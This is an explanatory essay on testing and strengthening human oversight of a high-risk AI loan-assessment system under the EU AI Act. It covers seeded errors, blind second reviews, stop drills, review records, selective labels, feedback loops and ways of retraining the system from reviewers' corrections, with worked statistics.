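Compliance checks tend to cover what an organisation has set up rather than what its reviewers can do. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into practical checks, which are either controls, such as documents and procedures, or tests. The checks for technical robustness include several tests, such as deliberate attacks on the system, but all seven checks for human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures how often operators notice that they should take over.

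Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also argues that an inspector can check that a company has assigned and trained its overseers, but that this is a poor guide to whether they can correct the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, goes further, claiming that regulators cannot verify this ability, so a provider can prove it only by promising to pay if oversight fails. That seems too pessimistic, because an organisation can measure the ability directly by placing known errors among the overseers' real cases.

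To seed errors, the lender needs someone outside the review team to choose closed files in which the system made a mistake that people later confirmed. She changes the names and dates, restores the wrong recommendation and puts the files in the queue. The software must block any resulting letter or payment. A colleague must also be ready to play the applicant, since reviewers may phone.

Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate then runs from about 50% to 69%. This is precise enough to show that reviewing the marked files is worthwhile if *F* is 5%, which is the lender's most important question, because even the bottom of the interval is well above the 30% catch rate required. But a modest decline would be hard to detect. If the team caught 50 of 100 the next month, the difference could easily be due to chance. To measure the catch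 rate to within 5 points, the lender would need about 370 seeded errors.

Seeded errors don't measure false overrides, so the lender should also add files in which it knows the recommendation was right. If reviewers override 5 of 100 such files, the interval for *F* runs from about 2% to 11%. In the worst case within both intervals, *H* is 50% and *F* is 11%, and a review would gain only 6 euros and cost 10. That combination is unlikely, but a second month of tests would make the lender more certain.

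The 200 test files take 17 minutes each, or about 57 hours a month. This would raise the workload of the lender's eight reviewers from 85% to 91% of capacity.

The errors planted to test reviewers should match the errors the system actually makes. In the emissions experiment, people caught most mistyped digits but missed most errors that violated a definition. A lender that planted mostly typing errors would see a high catch rate but learn little about the mistakes its reviewers are most likely to miss.

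### Blind second review

Seeds can contain only the kinds of error that someone has already discovered. To find others, the lender can draw a random sample of marked files that reviewers have decided and treat them like disputed files. A colleague decides each case from the file alone, and a third person settles any disagreements.

If about 40 files in a sample of 200 marked files contain errors, and the second reader finds 24 errors, of which the first reviewers had caught 14, the first reviewers' estimated catch rate is 14/24, or 58%. The second reader does not have to find every error for this estimate to work, but she must be as likely to find the errors the first reviewers missed as the ones they caught. With only 24 errors, the interval is wide, from about 39% to 76%, so the lender should pool several months of results.

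The method overstates the catch rate if both readers misunderstand the same rule, because neither notices errors involving that rule and the calculation leaves them out. Someone from another team, or a specialist in the credit rules, would be a better second reader than a close colleague of the first.

The sample also lets the lender apply what Walter considers the simplest test of oversight, which is to compare actual outcomes with those that would have followed without intervention. The lender has 440 errors a month with review and would have 600 without it. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further, calling for randomised trials before high-risk systems reach the market. A trial on live applications would mean letting some doubtful recommendations through unchecked, but the lender could run one on closed files.

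### Review times and stop drills

A very short review time can prove that a reviewer did not review a file properly, since nobody can read 12 pages of bank statements in 20 seconds. If the lender finds hundreds of approvals made that quickly, it doesn't need seeded errors to know that the oversight is nominal. It can also compare review times with the difficulty of the files, using measures such as the number of documents or how often blind second readers disagree. If reviewers spend nine minutes on simple and complicated applications alike, they may be working to a quota.

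Long reviews do not prove that oversight is effective. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and in the emissions experiment people spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. It helps to know whether the reviewer opened the document that contained the error, because she could not have caught it otherwise. If she opened it and still approved, she may need training, or the document may be hard to understand.

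None of these tests covers the supervisor who watches the system as a whole, so the lender needs drills for her. A tester feeds a fault into a copy of the system, such as a run of refusals for one postcode, and the alert reaches the supervisor through the usual channel. The tester records whether she stops the system before letters would go out, and with how much time to spare. The tester then checks whether every pending letter stops and whether employees know how to handle the waiting applications. Some drills should take place late on a Friday or when the usual supervisor is on holiday.

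Even after ten successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Drills can also cause accidents. Two days before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, a worker closed valves for a routine test and failed to reopen them, which cut off the backup water supply when the plant needed it. The tester's last task is therefore to confirm that everything is back to normal.

### How the tests can mislead

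Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors from clues such as a reused file, an odd date or an applicant who always answers the phone immediately. Suppose reviewers recognise 30 of 100 seeds and catch all of them, but catch only half of the other 70. Their measured catch rate is 65%, while their real rate is 50%. The lender should suspect this if reviewers catch a much larger share of seeded errors than of the errors found by blind second reviews. To make seeds harder to recognise, it can use each one only once and draw new ones from recent errors.

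Walter cites an experiment in which an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people spot the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their ability to spot the bias and their decisions. Reviewers should therefore learn which errors they missed, although each discussion of a missed seeded error also teaches them to recognise seeded errors. The lender could discuss the error in the file without showing how the tester disguised it.

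Reviewers can meet a target without reviewing any better. If a manager demands an override rate of 16%, a reviewer who is below it can override a few files at random. A target for catching seeded errors is safer but can still backfire, because a reviewer can raise her catch rate by overriding whenever she has the slightest doubt. The more suspicious reviewer in the earlier comparison caught 83% of the errors but left 340 errors in the marked files after review, while her more cautious colleague caught 60% and left 240. A lender that paid a bonus for catching seeded errors would reward the reviewer who left more errors. If the lender needs a single figure, it should use the number of errors left after review.

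The tests are also a form of surveillance. Records of every click and pause reveal when an employee is tired, unwell or distracted, and a manager could use them to push people to work faster. The lender could also use missed seeds to blame a reviewer for the results of its own staffing decisions. Its rule that a missed seed never affects pay gives some protection.

The lender also gains little from scoring individual reviewers each month. With 100 seeds shared among eight reviewers, each sees about 12. A reviewer who catches seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 32% to 81%. The lender can publish the team's result, privately show each reviewer the cases she missed, and delete the detailed timings after a short period. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

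### If the reviewers fail

When the AI Act was still a draft, Walter proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. If the tests showed that people failed to prevent harm, made it worse or introduced new biases, the law should limit or prohibit the oversight. The article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar case for testing, but argues that if human oversight cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form.

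Suppose the lender's reviewers caught only 60 of the 400 errors in the marked files and created 80 new ones. Under Walter's rule, the lender might have to stop the reviews and let the recommendations take effect, although one in five would be wrong. Under the magazine's rule, the lender would stop using the system for these files until the system or the reviewers improved.

Walter's rule makes sense where the system is good enough by itself. The lender already applies the rule to the 8,000 unmarked recommendations, because reviewing them would create more errors than it caught. The system is not good enough by itself for the marked files, and removing an ineffective safeguard does not improve it.

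Walter's rule also gives a company that wants full automation a reason to fail the test. It could hire untrained reviewers, give them a minute for each file, and present the result as proof that human review doesn't help. If failure meant withdrawing the system instead, the company would have a strong reason to give its reviewers enough time and training. Under either rule, a fair test would require giving reviewers the conditions they need and then checking that the company provides the same conditions in daily work.

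The final Act adopted neither rule. The lender would have to assign competent overseers even if a test showed they caught few errors. But the Act does not require a person to approve each recommendation, so the lender could end a harmful review as long as someone still monitored the system and could override its decisions or stop it.

If reviewers failed on the marked files, the lender's third option would be to hide the recommendations and let its employees decide those 2,000 applications themselves. This would take about as long as reviewing them does now, and the blind second reviews would already have given the lender some idea of how well employees decide on their own.

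## Recording reviews so that they can be learned from

The lender's reviewers decide 2,000 marked files a month, and each decision could help someone improve the system. To make that possible, the lender needs to record more than the logs that the AI Act requires. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty and still fail to support oversight.

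### What a review record contains

Suppose an applicant wants a loan that requires an income of 2,600 euros a month. Her payslips show 2,400 euros, so the system recommends refusal. The reviewer reads her employment contract and finds that it guarantees a thirteenth month's salary every year, which the credit rules count as income. That brings her average to 2,600 euros, so the reviewer approves the loan.

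| Field | Entry | Why the lender keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application 0417 as it stood on 3 March: form, three payslips, contract, bank statements | Someone else can decide the case again from the same facts |
| Versions | System 3.2, credit rules 14 | A later version may no longer make this error |
| Output and confidence | Refuse, 58% confident, marked as uncertain | The lender can check how reliable the confidence score is |
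| What the reviewer saw, in order | All documents; then, after her first decision (approve), the recommendation and its explanation | Her first decision was independent of the recommendation |
| Final decision | Override: approve | This is what the applicant received |
| Reason | "Contract, page 2, guarantees a 13th salary. Rule 4.2 counts it, so income is 2,600 euros." | A colleague can check it |
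| Time taken | 16 minutes, 13 of them before the recommendation | A 20-second review would be poor evidence |
| Selection | Marked as uncertain; chance of review 100% | The lender needs this to estimate errors in files nobody read |
| Reviewer | R5 | Some people's overrides are more reliable than others' |
| Colleague's blind decision | Approve | It supports the override |
| Later outcome | No missed payments after 12 months | The lender can test whether its rules pick people who repay |

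The last field measures something different from the decision, because an applicant who met every credit rule can still lose her job and default.

Most of these fields are familiar from software design. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents, would record who approved an action and on what authority, what information they had, what they decided and when, and anything they changed. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, flags logs that lack the version information needed to reproduce a result. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) repeated an experiment about five months later using a model name that did not fix the version, so it could not separate the effect of its settings from changes over time.

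The order of events matters because it shows how much the system could have influenced the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues note that having people record their own view first leaves an audit trail. Here, the trail shows that the reviewer wanted to approve the loan before she knew the system's recommendation.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets two conditions for a good enough record. It has to be accurate, and someone who knows nothing about the case beyond the record and the material it refers to must be able to explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, retrace it and dispute it. Software can check only part of this. When Brandes tested his own record format, the automatic check accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all empty.

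### Getting usable reasons

Brandes wants whoever makes a decision to write down their reasons at the time, because a later reader cannot tell a reason written afterwards from a rationalisation. But people often write little, or write something untrue.

The best evidence comes from doctors who override warnings about drug interactions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides in American primary care, where the software made doctors choose a reason. In 121 of the overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the doctor chose "will monitor as recommended", but patients' charts showed that this happened in only 43 cases. Doctors chose "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues,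 2022) found no recorded reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless characters.

The lender's reviewers have more time than a doctor responding to an on-screen warning. Still, the lender should ask them for details a colleague can verify, such as a page and a rule number, and compare a few of their reasons with the files each month. It should also avoid giving people a motive to falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

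### Why an override is not a correct label

To improve a system from examples, someone has to attach the right answer, or label, to each one. Using the reviewer's final decision as the label would introduce errors, because reviewers sometimes override correct recommendations. At the lender's assumed rates (H = 60%, F = 5%), reviewers override 320 marked recommendations a month, 80 of which are correct. A quarter of the labels from these overrides would be wrong.

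The real share could be much higher or lower. Slight and colleagues judged 68% of the overrides they reviewed appropriate, though they had picked the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerned drugs that can harm the kidneys, only 29% of 289 overrides were appropriate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. But according to the working-paper version, the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Pooling all the judges' overrides would hide the useful ones, which is a good reason to record who made each decision.

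An approval is weaker evidence than an override, even though approvals are right more often. The lender's reviewers approve 1,680 marked recommendations, and about 90% of these (1,520) are correct. But 80% of all marked recommendations were correct before review. The table below uses odds to separate what the review adds from what was already likely.

| Reviewer's decision | Odds before review | Review multiplies them by | Odds after review |
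|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Override (odds that the system is wrong) | 1 to 4 | H/F = 12 | 3 to 1 |
| Approval (odds that the system is right) | 4 to 1 | (1 − F)/(1 − H) = 2.4 | 9.5 to 1 |

An override changes the odds five times as much as an approval does. If a reviewer approves everything, her approvals don't change the odds, so they add no information.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) describes three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's blood values and accepts. A nurse practitioner overrides the recommendation because he has never started this drug on his own. A third clinician accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor's decision is good evidence about whether the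 recommendation was right.

If 35 of 50 doctors avoided a good drug because they lacked confidence, a system that learned from their overrides would stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues therefore propose estimating each clinician's skill and giving more weight to the decisions of skilled clinicians. They work for a company developing this approach and have not yet published tests of its predictions.

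### Sorting overrides by cause

Before anyone changes the system, the lender needs to know why each override happened. An analyst who did not review the file can ask three questions in order. Was the override right under the credit rules in force that day? If it was, had the lender changed the rule without updating the system? If the rule had not changed, did the system receive the fact that decided the case?

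| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer error | The reviewer counts a voluntary bonus that the rules exclude | Keep the system's answer as the label and discuss the rule with the reviewer |
| Policy change | The minimum income fell on 1 March, and the system still uses the old figure | Update the figure, and do not mix cases decided under different rules |
| Missing information | The system reads payslips but not contracts | Supply the contract, or send such cases to a person |
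| System error | The system had the contract and the rule but got the income wrong | Use the case as a corrected example |

The thirteenth salary belongs under missing information. If the lender labelled a hundred correct overrides like this one "approve" and trained the system on them without the contracts, the system might learn to wrongly approve people who earn 2,400 euros and have no thirteenth salary.

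A system error may also have nothing to do with the model. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that used diagnoses from a general problem list instead of the reason for admission. Another alert, meant for staff admitting a patient, also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. Staff had good reason to dismiss such alerts, and the remedy was to correct the conditions that triggered them.

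Singh and colleagues use five categories, which overlap with the lender's four. Their "context" overrides involve missing information, and their "protocol" overrides follow an institution's own rules. They also set aside "workflow" overrides, where a doctor agrees with the advice but has no time to act on it during that visit. They have to infer the category from patterns because clinicians do not label their overrides this way. The lender has written reasons and blind second decisions, so it should have to guess less.

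Policy changes are easy to mistake for a decline in the system. *The Digital Apprentice* proposes checking whether the people have changed their method, the system has got worse, or the criteria have changed. If the criteria have changed, it proposes reassessing old results under the new ones. A sudden rise in the lender's overrides on 2 March is therefore a reason to check the rulebook for changes before concluding that the model has got worse.

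### When reviewers disagree

If the readers' mistakes are independent, 210 of the 320 overrides stand after the lender's blind second readings and the third person's rulings, and about 202 of those are right. The overrides that stand are therefore fairly reliable labels, with 96% correct instead of 75%.

Of the other 110 overrides, which were reversed, about 38 were right, so the lender would be wrong about a third of the time if it recorded them all as reviewer errors. It should either label them as disputed and ask a specialist in the credit rules to decide them, or leave them out of the training data.

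The lender should keep all three decisions, because the majority vote alone doesn't show where reviewers disagree. If reviewers repeatedly split over thirteenth salaries that an employer may withhold in a bad year, rule 4.2 is probably unclear. Someone then has to clarify the rule before anyone can say what the system should have done.

Slight and colleagues handled disagreement in a similar way. One researcher examined the charts for all 338 appropriate overrides, a second independently examined 80 of them, and they discussed any differences with a third. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A high kappa is less reassuring when the reviewers have all seen the same recommendation, because their judgments are then not independent.

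### Errors in files that nobody read

Even perfect labels can mislead if they come from an unusual group of cases. Assume for now that everyone who checks a file finds every error and reports no false ones. The 2,000 marked files would then contain 400 errors, a rate of 20%. If the lender applied that rate to all 10,000 applications, it would expect 2,000 errors, but there are only 600.

The lender can correct this with a random audit. Suppose it increases its usual sample of unmarked files from 200 to 400 for one month. At an error rate of 2.5%, it should expect to find 10 errors. Each audited file has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it represents 20 unmarked files.

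| Group | Applications | Files checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Unmarked | 8,000 | 400 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,400 | 410 | | 600 |

The weighted estimate is 600 errors in 10,000 files, which matches the true rate of 6%. Without the weights, the estimate from the 2,400 checked files would be 17%. The weights are correct only if software picks the files at random. If an employee adds a few files that look suspicious, each error she finds in them counts 20 times, although it represents only one file.

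The result also depends on which files happen to be sampled. If the audit finds 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 100 to 360 errors among all the unmarked files, which puts the overall rate between about 5% and 7.6%. The larger sample takes 100 extra hours, 12 more than the eight reviewers have free, so the lender would have to postpone that month's test with seeded errors.

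These calculations assume that the auditors find every error, but real auditors will miss some. If they found 60% of the errors in both groups and made no false objections, the estimate would fall to 3.6%. False objections distort the estimate more in the unmarked group. A single reader with the lender's usual rates would find 6 of the 10 errors and object to about 19 correct recommendations. After weighting, the lender would estimate about 510 errors among the unmarked files instead of 200.

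The lender could try to correct for this. The formula that links the override rate *r* to the error rate *p* can be rearranged as

*p* = (*r* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

For the marked files, this gives the correct answer, (16% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 20%. For the unmarked files, a single reader would override 6.4%, and the formula gives 2.5%, which is also correct. But if the lender mistakenly used 4% for F, it would get 4.2%, and if it used 6%, it would get 0.7%. A test with 100 correct files cannot measure F that precisely. The lender would do better to make the audit itself more accurate, with two blind readers, a specialist to settle disagreements, and time to phone the applicant.

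### Applicants who never get the chance to repay

An auditor can check a refusal against the credit rules, but nobody can observe whether the refused applicant would have repaid. If the system refuses 30% of unmarked applicants, the lender never learns this for 2,400 people a month.

This is the selective labels problem, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on outcomes that people can observe only because of earlier human decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two more examples. Courts can observe whether defendants fail to appear only if a judge has released them, and child welfare agencies observe some outcomes only for families they have investigated.

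A lender that tests its system only on approved applicants will overestimate how well the system works, because those are the applicants the lender considered least risky. Weighting solved the audit problem because every unmarked file had some chance of selection. But if the lender refuses everyone in a certain group, it has no approved applicants from that group to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail in this situation, even if the decision-makers used no hidden information.

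The problem is worse when reviewers use information the system does not have. Suppose a reviewer phones applicants with short contracts and refuses those who say their job is about to end. The others get loans and mostly repay. If the lender records the repayments but not the phone calls, the system could learn that short contracts are safe and then approve people the reviewer would have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of lenders who manually reject applicants because of court judgments that the scoring model does not take into account. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases one can sometimes calculate only a range for how well a model would perform. The lender should therefore record both the call and what the reviewer learned from it.

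The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see who repays. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from a real lender, but few researchers do. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that collecting it is very costly because the lender has to lend to high-risk people it would normally refuse. The loans can also harm people who cannot repay them. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes instead, the scoring model improved only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful. Their results suggest that profit rises by about 8% when a lender uses the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

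Another option is to use experts' decisions where outcomes are missing. If experienced reviewers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, their agreement may be good evidence that refusal is right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combined consistent decisions with observed outcomes and got the best results in nearly all its simulations. The method fails when the experts share a bias. For example, a lender whose reviewers all distrust foreign employers would build that distrust into the system.

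### How a system confirms its own errors

Reviewers who follow the system's advice also affect the labels used to judge it. If the lender treats their final decisions on marked files as the right answers, the system agrees with 1,680 of 2,000 and appears 84% accurate, although the true figure is 80%. If the reviewers became tired and their rates fell to H = 30% and F = 2%, the system would appear 92% accurate without having changed, and if they accepted all its advice, it would appear 100% accurate.

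In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 people. In its main part, participants read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4.

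The researchers then scored GPT-4's suggestions against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. The same suggestions scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen the suggestions as text. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested, compared with 81% to 87% after seeing the suggestions. The number of excerpts labelled as being about "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

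Five people labelled each excerpt, but this did not remove the effect because they had all seen the same suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which someone could easily mistake for better evidence. The participants were also more confident in their answers.

They were crowdworkers on a task with no definite right answers, so some suggestions may have helped them notice themes they would have missed. Loan reviewers have written rules, so they should be harder to sway. But expertise does not remove the effect, at least for labelling text. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), the similarity between expert annotators' labels and a model's rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once the annotators saw the model's suggestions.

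Neither experiment trained a new model on the influenced labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a version of this retraining in which each round added some examples labelled by people and some by the current model. Retraining made the models more accurate but also more biased, so a lender that tracked only overall accuracy could miss the increase in bias.

The lender's system might wrongly refuse applicants with foreign income and mark these cases as uncertain. A reviewer accepts the refusals, and the lender stores them as correct. The next version learns from these records and becomes more confident about refusing such applicants. It may then stop marking their cases as uncertain, so that reviewers no longer see them. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers to address such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning during use.

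The lender can limit the problem by recording whether each label came from someone who had seen the recommendation. It can use blind decisions to train and test the system, and keep final decisions as a record of what applicants received. Its reviewers already decide marked files before they open the recommendation, so it has blind labels for all 2,000, although the reviewers can still see that the system was uncertain about these files. To remove that clue, the lender could put marked files and the random sample in the same queue and show the mark only after the first decision.

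## Using review records to improve the system

In March, colleagues who had not seen the first decision confirmed 210 of the overrides on the lender's marked files. Suppose an analyst sorts these overrides by cause. In 70 cases the system never received the employment contract, and in 50 it applied a minimum income that the lender had already lowered. In 82 it had the right facts and rules but got the answer wrong, and in the other 8 the reviewers were wrong. Retraining the system on all 210 cases would be excessive, because 128 of them don't call for retraining.

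### Starting with changes that are easy to undo

The lender should begin with the change that affects the fewest applications and is easiest to reverse. Updating the minimum income affects only applicants whose incomes are near it, but retraining the system can change the recommendation on any of the 10,000 applications, including the 9,400 it already gets right.

| Change | Evidence that justifies it | How to undo it |
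|---|---|---|
| Repair the input or the screen | Confirmed errors share a missing, outdated or misleading fact | Restore the old input or screen |
| Move the review threshold | The measured error rate of a group is on the other side of 11% | Restore the old threshold |
| Add a rule or a stored correction | Several confirmed errors have the same reason, and someone can write it down or find similar cases | Delete the entry |
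| Retrain on corrected cases | Many errors remain although the system has the facts, and no simple rule covers them | Return to the previous version |
| Train on preferences or rewards | No single answer is right, and what people prefer agrees with an independent measure of quality | Return to the previous version, though it may be hard to tell what went wrong |

An engineer can test a repair on old files before making it permanent. She attaches the contracts to the 70 applications and runs them again. If the system now gets 60 right, the missing contracts were the main cause of the errors. If it gets only 10 right, the system can't use the contracts properly, and the lender also needs to add a rule or retrain it. The screen may also need repair if reviewers keep counting a voluntary bonus as income because it is listed next to the salary.

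Moving the threshold makes sense when the system errs in a group of cases that it doesn't mark. Suppose six months of random samples contain 1,200 unmarked files, 60 of them from applicants with foreign income, and the system was wrong about 12 of those 60. The error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 32%, so even the bottom of the interval is above the lender's 11% threshold. About 400 such applications arrive each month. At the usual rates, reviewing them would catch 48 errors, create 16 and save about 12,000 euros after review costs. It would take about 113 hours, so the lender would have to hire a ninth reviewer.

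### Written lessons and stored examples

An engineer can add a rule that multiplies monthly pay by 13/12 when the contract guarantees a thirteenth salary. The rule takes an afternoon to write, anyone can read it, and the lender can delete it if it causes trouble.

When a system uses a language model, such rules can be instructions in ordinary language. In *VeriPhy*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a system that looks for flaws in AI-generated videos. A language model reads the prompt for a video and lists things to check, such as whether the right number of objects appears. When the system missed a flaw that a person had recorded, software wrote a lesson for similar prompts. One lesson was to check an exact number at the beginning, middle and end of the video. The researchers reduced the lessons to 33 distinct ones and added them to the language model's instructions, without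 retraining it.

They then tested the system on 306 other videos with 502 recorded flaws, leaving out any video whose prompt repeated a prompt that the lessons were based on. The system found 340 flaws without the lessons and 375 with them, a net gain of 35. With the lessons, it found 62 flaws it had missed without them, but missed 27 it had found without them.

The system found 375 flaws using only the first eight lessons, which were drawn from 25 videos. The next 25 lessons changed which flaws it found but not how many. The first eight lessons all concerned actions, yet they also helped the system find errors in on-screen text. Xu and colleagues think these lessons taught the system to split complicated requirements into smaller checks in general. The number of claims it checked per video rose from 9.5 to 15.1 with eight lessons and to 16.7 with all 33. The additional checks may also have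 led to more false alarms, which the test did not count.

The lender can expect its list of rules to reach a similar point, where adding a rule helps some applicants and hurts about as many others. It should therefore test each new rule on cases the system already gets right, as well as on the errors that prompted the rule.

A stored correction can also be an example instead of a rule. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a detector that looks for defects in photographs of factory products. The detector keeps a memory bank of small image regions from good products. It compares each region of a new photograph with the nine most similar regions in the bank and raises an alarm if any region differs too much. When an engineer marks an alarm as false, the software adds regions from that photograph to the bank,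 and the correction takes effect immediately.

The researchers started some detectors with only ten photographs of good products. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between these detectors and ones built from the full training set. The detectors improved significantly in 12 of 15 product categories and got significantly worse in none.

Adding every region from a corrected photograph could make the detector worse when the memory already covered a product well. Abbas and colleagues therefore added only regions that were sufficiently different from those already stored, which left one category significantly worse. They also tried to correct missed defects by deleting stored regions that resembled them, but this had almost no effect, and all of the improvement came from corrected false alarms. They simulated the engineer using the correct answers, so they did not test the effect of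 her mistakes. They expect a wrong label to do the most damage when the memory is small.

A loan system could likewise look up application 0417 when it processes a similar contract. But two contracts can look alike and require opposite decisions. If one guarantees a thirteenth salary and another lets the employer withhold it in a bad year, the stored example could lead the system to approve someone it should refuse. With a written rule, a reviewer can at least see which clause matters.

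### Asking people about the most informative cases

Retraining needs labelled cases, and the people best able to label them have little time. Active learning is a way to choose which cases to give them:

1. Train the system on the cases whose answers are known.
2. Have it predict the answers to unlabelled cases.
3. Select the cases expected to teach it the most, usually those about which it is least certain.
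4. Ask a person for the answers.
5. Retrain the system with the new answers, then repeat the process.

A yes-or-no answer gives an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information, where *p* is the probability of one of the answers. Checking whether a recommendation is wrong gives the lender about 0.72 bits for a marked file (*p* = 20%) and 0.17 bits for an unmarked one (*p* = 2.5%). An hour spent on marked files therefore yields roughly four times as much information about the system's errors as an hour spent on unmarked ones.

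However, more answers won't help if the system lacks the fact that decides the case. The lender also still needs its random sample to find errors the system makes with high confidence.

In tests by Abbas and colleagues, asking about the most uncertain images worked no better than asking about random ones, although they note that it usually works better. Their reviewers had time to work through nearly all the errors, so the order made little difference. The same is true of the lender's marked files, because reviewers already decide all 2,000. Active learning would help the lender more where review time is scarce, such as the ten hours a month that a specialist in the credit rules might have for disputed files.

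### Retraining on corrected answers

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. In the simplest form, the model sees an input and training raises the probability of the correct answer by reducing the loss

*L* = −log *P*(correct answer | input).

For application 0417, the system assigned a probability of 58% to refusal and 42% to approval, the correct answer. The loss is −log 0.42, or 0.87. If a later version assigns approval a probability of 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. When the answer is a text, the model predicts it piece by piece, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for each piece.

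In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model using people's edits as the correct answers. The model suggests code to developers at Tencent Cloud based on what comes before and after the cursor. Software tracks the gap at the cursor until the developer moves on, then saves whatever code is there. A second language model trims this to the piece the developer needed when the suggestion appeared. Filters then remove faulty code, passwords and personal data, and the first model trains on the remaining pieces.

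About one in eleven examples has no code, so that the model also learns when to suggest nothing. The researchers found that with too many of these examples, the model made suggestions too rarely.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.01% with the old model and 37.55% with the new one. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% within the company and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside it.

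Both measures depend on what developers accept, which may not be right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the saved code can be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround. If a developer accepts faulty code without reading it and the filters don't remove it, the fault becomes a training example. The lender is better placed because it can check a correction against written rules and blind decisions.

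The lender shouldn't retrain its system on the 82 errors alone. If 60 of them were wrong refusals, the system might simply learn to approve more people. The training set should also include ordinary files that the system got right, in realistic proportions.

Training a model only on correct examples can still make it worse at some tasks. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on customer-service conversations in which they had completed the task. About three quarters of these conversations concerned airlines, where the tasks were easier for the models. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on new tasks had risen from 28% to 35% for airlines, but had fallen from 11% to 6% for shops and from 32% to 10% for telephone services, which it had never practised. This is more a warning than a firm result, because there were only three runs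 and the fall for shops was small enough to be noise. But a lender that trained its system mostly on corrections to salaried applicants' cases would have reason to check whether its decisions about self-employed applicants had got worse.

### Turning a correction into a preference

Some of the lender's outputs have no single right answer. Suppose the system also writes refusal letters, and one of them reads: "Your application did not meet our income criteria." A reviewer changes it to: "Your payslips show 2,400 euros a month, and this loan requires 2,600. If your contract guarantees a thirteenth salary, please send us a copy." Both letters are true, but the second is more useful.

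The two letters form a preference pair. An engineer can use such pairs to train a scoring model, which gives each letter *y* for an application *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). With *y*⁺ for the corrected letter and *y*⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the scoring model gives the corrected letter 0.2 and the rejected one 1.2, the difference is −1 and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the scores so that the corrected letter scores higher. If the corrected letter later scores 1.5 and the rejected one −0.5, the difference is 2 and the loss is 0.13. After thousands of pairs, the scoring model can grade letters that nobody has compared. The engineer then trains the letter-writing model to produce letters that score higher.

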